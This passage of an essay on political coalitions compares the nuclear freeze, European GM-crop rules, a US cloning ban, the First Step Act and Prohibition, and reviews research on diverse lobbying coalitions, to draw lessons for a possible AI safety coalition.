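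Reagan's staff looked for ways to defeat the campaign without mocking it. One adviser argued in 1982 that the White House could not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the movement's language. An anonymous memo that December suggested dividing Catholics by talking about abortion, since the bishops opposed both abortion and the arms race.

The nuclear freeze campaign came close in Congress, then won a victory that changed very little. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected a freeze in June 1982 and endorsed Reagan's own arms talks instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982). The House did much the same in August, by 204 votes to 202. The White House had called or written to virtually every wavering member, according to the Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come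 November*.

Democrats gained seats in the midterms, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reports that both sides claimed victory after more than 40 hours of debate. Both could do so because the resolution, as summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, asked negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze and let the United States keep modernising and deploying weapons in the meantime. Reagan's supporters had also added a clause that would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

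Illinois Issues (1983) judged that a resolution meant to repudiate Reagan's policy neither endorsed nor wholly repudiated it. Reagan called the text "greatly improved" but still refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn, though it was nonbinding and would not have stopped any missiles even if the Senate had passed it.

Maar thinks the campaign's success hurt it, because its slogan became so popular that politicians could endorse it without committing to much. The week after the House passed the resolution, Congress authorised money for the new MX missile. Reagan had also offered the public another answer to the fear of nuclear war in March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the year before, partly as a reply to the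 freeze.

The campaign may still have influenced what Reagan did next. By 1985 he was talking about eliminating nuclear weapons, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Historians such as Lawrence Wittner and David Cortright give the movement some of the credit. Others, including Paul Lettow, say Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Maar also credits the movement, relying on memos that show how much it worried the White House. The memos are good evidence that Reagan's staff changed how he talked about nuclear war, but much weaker evidence that protesters caused the treaty, which also depended on a new Soviet leader.

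The nuclear freeze movement had one early effect on an actual weapon, the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement with the votes of December 1982, when Congress held up money for the missile, and calls this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The rebellion lasted only about five months.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

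European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won laws that have lasted much longer. Large shipments of GM soybeans began arriving from the United States in late 1996. Earlier that year, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Many Europeans were reluctant to believe further official reassurances about food.

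Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth worried about the environment. Consumer groups wanted labels so people could choose. Some farmers, notably José Bové's Confédération paysanne in France, objected to the power of multinational seed companies, and some destroyed GM crops. Supermarkets then removed GM ingredients from their own brands, because they gave shoppers no obvious benefit and cost little to replace.

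The European coalition against GM crops had an advantage that campaigners for a new law usually lack, because the crops needed approval and a few sympathetic governments could delay it. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2003 it adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing GM food. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of EU-approved GM crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals that ate it.

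Many scientists think these rules are aimed at the wrong risk. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. If so, regulators should assess what a new plant does rather than how it was made. A crop that survives weedkiller, for instance, may encourage farmers to spray more whether it comes from genetic engineering or ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules cover plants made by newer gene-editing techniques, although plants altered by older methods using radiation or chemicals are exempt. In 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules for many gene-edited plants.

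In the GM case, farmers who wanted to keep multinational seed companies out got much of what they asked for, but people who wanted protection from dangerous food got rules that probably made them little safer. An AI safety movement that joined a populist coalition could likewise end up with a popular, strict and durable law that limited AI companies' power without reducing catastrophic risk. The GM case also suggests that such a law could be hard to correct, because the partners who are satisfied with it would have no reason to reopen it.

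### A cloning ban and a prison reform

In the United States, an alliance between religious conservatives and left-wing critics of biotechnology came fairly close to banning human cloning. The conservatives objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them. Critics on the left, such as the activist Jeremy Rifkin, feared that companies would turn human reproduction into a business and that cloning would lead to designer babies. Both groups supported a ban on cloning for any purpose, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. The House passed it by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001.

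Almost every senator opposed cloning to produce a baby. They disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and take stem cells from it instead of implanting it. Patients' groups hoped this would lead to new treatments. Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, supported a rival bill that would have banned only cloning to produce a baby. Conservatives who wanted to ban both kinds thought that bill was worse than no law, because it would have allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but made it a crime to let one develop into a child.

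Neither bill could get the 60 votes it needed. The House passed the full ban again in 2003, but the Senate again did not. Congress therefore failed to prohibit something hardly anyone defended. The ban's supporters kept control of their demand and did not weaken it, but they could not accept a law containing only the part that nearly everybody agreed on.

The First Step Act of 2018 is an example of the opposite. Conservatives supported prison reform because prisons were expensive, or because they believed in redemption and distrusted government power. Progressives were more concerned about racial injustice and the number of Americans in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union eventually supported the bill, as did organisations funded by the conservative Koch brothers.

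In 2016, Republican leaders never gave a more ambitious bill to shorten sentences a vote in the full Senate. In May 2018 the House passed a narrower bill about rehabilitation and early release, despite objections from civil rights groups that wanted sentencing reform too. The Senate then added a few modest changes to sentencing, such as applying an earlier reduction in penalties for crack cocaine to people already in prison. These changes won over many of the objectors, and the Senate passed the bill 87–12.

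The Act covered only federal prisons, which hold roughly a tenth of America's prisoners, and it excluded people convicted of certain crimes from the new credits towards early release. Supporters could accept these limits because even a small law would let some people go home sooner. A small AI law might also be worth having, but its benefits would be harder to see.

Other conditions were unusually good. Jared Kushner, whose father had been in prison, was the president's son-in-law and pressed for the bill inside the White House. Conservatives had also spent years persuading other conservatives to support reform. The political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, who studied this change before the Act passed, stress that Republicans listened to people whose conservatism they already trusted. On this account, each side reached the same reform through its own arguments, without the right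 having to compromise with the left. This suggests that safety advocates may gain more from conservatives who are convinced of their case than from joint events with progressives.

### Studies of many coalitions

In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions whose members had more varied interests got the policy they wanted significantly more often on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less often on issues that attracted little.

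Her explanation is that dissimilar partners can show politicians that a policy has broad support, but they find it harder to cooperate and risk their reputations. When many groups are lobbying, politicians have more reason to fear the consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, and the partners have more reason to overcome their differences. AI legislation attracted plenty of lobbying by 2026, so her results favour a diverse coalition, though they might have favoured a specialist one a few years earlier.

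Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2017) studies an earlier stage of lawmaking, when a congressional committee decides whether to work on a bill. It uses public positions that interest groups took on 4,757 bills between 2005 and 2014. It measures diversity as the number of different industries or causes supporting a bill minus the number opposing it, so three drug companies count as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

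He then estimated how the odds that a committee would amend or approve a bill varied with this measure, after allowing for the size of each side, campaign contributions, the sponsor's position and other factors. The coefficient was 0.0331, so each extra interest multiplied the odds by *e*^0.0331, or about 1.034. Ten extra interests would multiply them by 1.39, raising a 10% chance to about 13.4%.

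That calculation holds the number of supporting groups constant, but recruiting a new kind of ally also makes a campaign larger. In Lorenz's model, bills were less likely to get committee action when they had more supporters relative to opponents or when the gap between the two sides was wider, and more likely when there was more lobbying overall. The next table combines these estimates for a bill that starts with a 10% chance of committee action and then gains ten supporting groups. It leaves out campaign contributions, which had no statistically clear association with committee action.

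| Position before the new groups join | Each brings a new interest | All from interests already on board |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters already outnumber opponents | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Opponents outnumber supporters by more than ten | 16.4% | 12.3% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that adding ten more AI safety organisations would help little or even do harm, unless the opponents were ahead. Adding ten groups that each represent a different interest would help, but only modestly. A bill sponsored by a majority-party member of the right committee had about 12 times the odds of one sponsored by a minority-party member outside it. Matching that would take about 76 extra interests, with everything else held constant. Choosing the right sponsor may therefore help a bill more than years of coalition-building.

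These are only correlations. Coalitions were not assigned to bills at random, the way participants were in the experiments on protest, and groups may prefer to support bills that already look likely to advance. The outcome is also only committee action, and most bills that get through a committee are still far from becoming law.

LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, in which Lorenz explains his results, reports that a coalition's diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Committee leaders then have more reason to look for signs that a bill can survive. In January 2027, the United States will again have a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, as it did in 2007–08, a period covered by Lorenz's data.

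He also gives two examples from 2017. The groups opposing the Republicans' healthcare bill represented more interests than its supporters did, and the bill failed. More groups opposed the Republicans' tax bill than supported it, but the opponents were less diverse, and the bill passed. But the Republican majority also agreed more about cutting taxes than about replacing Obamacare.

Robin Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), about coalitions in American social policy, suggests that diversity might help because a message is more persuasive when unlike groups send it together. According to Lorenz's summary, Phinney also found that such coalitions are more likely to form when an issue is prominent, when people are unsure what a bill will do, and when the contest is close enough for a new ally to tip it. These conditions can also affect whether a bill succeeds, which makes the effect of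 diversity hard to measure. Lorenz allowed for prominence and closeness, but had no good measure of uncertainty, which is especially high for AI.

After a law passes, agencies usually write the detailed rules, and different allies may help at that stage. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), Maraam Dwidar analysed joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisations, but not from bipartisan ones. Coalitions also had more influence on less prominent issues, whereas Junk found that diversity helped more on prominent ones. The results may differ because officials writing technical rules need less political cover than legislators do. For AI, a left-right alliance that helped to pass a law might add little when an agency later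 decided how to test models.

None of this research shows whether the laws were good. Junk measured whether coalitions got what they wanted, which a coalition could do even after dropping its founders' main concern from its demands. A coalition that is diverse by Lorenz's measure also isn't necessarily a left-right alliance, since ten industries and causes could all lean the same way politically.

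### How much the five cases can teach

The partners agreed on the text of a law more fully in some of the five cases than in others, and this seems to have mattered more than whether they shared a motive.

| Campaign | Did the partners agree on a text? | Result | What happened to the founders' aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes, though "intoxicating" was vague | Constitutional amendment, later repealed | Survived until repeal |
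| Nuclear freeze | Yes, but Congress weakened it | Non-binding resolution in one chamber | Weakened in Congress; later influence disputed |
| GM crops | On restrictions, with different priorities | Lasting restrictions | Survived for some partners |
| Cloning ban | Yes, but too few senators did | Passed the House only | Survived without becoming law |
| First Step Act | Yes, after narrowing it | Federal law | Partly achieved |

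Allies did not clearly push out the founders' aim before the decisive votes in any of these campaigns, which counts somewhat against Leicht's fear of capture. The freeze campaign later merged with another peace group and took up many other issues, but it had already lost momentum. Politicians who adopted the campaign's language damaged it more than members with other priorities did. President Trump's voluntary testing order and the White House accord could harm AI safety in a similar way, by letting politicians say they had dealt with the danger.

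However, capture would be easier in an AI coalition than in most of these. The League could recruit a suffragist and a nativist without changing its demand, because both wanted the saloons closed. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction may want different laws. A ban on superintelligence would be most like the League's approach, because legislators could vote for or against it and partners could support it for their own reasons. The ban could also have the League's problem with definitions, as the changes to the Sanders-Casar bill suggest.

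The freeze most closely resembles AI in the danger people feared, the rivalry between two powers and the need for inspections. But governments owned the missiles, while AI belongs to companies with investors and customers. Many people use AI at work and would miss it. In that respect AI is more like alcohol, which people kept buying after it became illegal. GM food was easier to restrict because European shoppers hardly noticed its absence, and prison reform had no opponent with nearly as much money as the AI industry.

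The coalitions also moved at different speeds. The League took 26 years from its founding to ratification. The freeze reached the House floor within about two years of Forsberg's proposal, but only as a nonbinding resolution. The First Step Act is probably the quickest precedent for a binding law, and conservatives had worked toward it for about a decade. If the shorter forecasts for dangerous AI are right, none of the coalitions that won binding laws moved fast enough.

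Advocates can also easily choose the precedent that supports their argument. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the British campaign against the slave trade offered a hopeful lesson, and a pessimist could cite the polarisation of climate policy in reply. All five coalitions here got far enough to be remembered. A fair comparison would also include the many others that must have broken up before they had a bill or a march.

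Even a fair sample of five cases would be too small to show why some coalitions succeeded. Suppose we look for a feature, such as a narrow demand or a friendly president, that all the successes have and all the failures lack, or the reverse. A feature unrelated to success, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would have a 1 in 16 chance of fitting one of these patterns. A historian could think of many more than ten such features, but even with ten independent ones, the chance that at least one would fit is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%.

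A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Prohibition shows that a coalition whose members have incompatible motives can keep its founders' demand and write it into the Constitution. Broad support does not guarantee a law, however. The cloning ban was never enacted, even though a majority of the House supported it and nearly everyone agreed on the worst danger.
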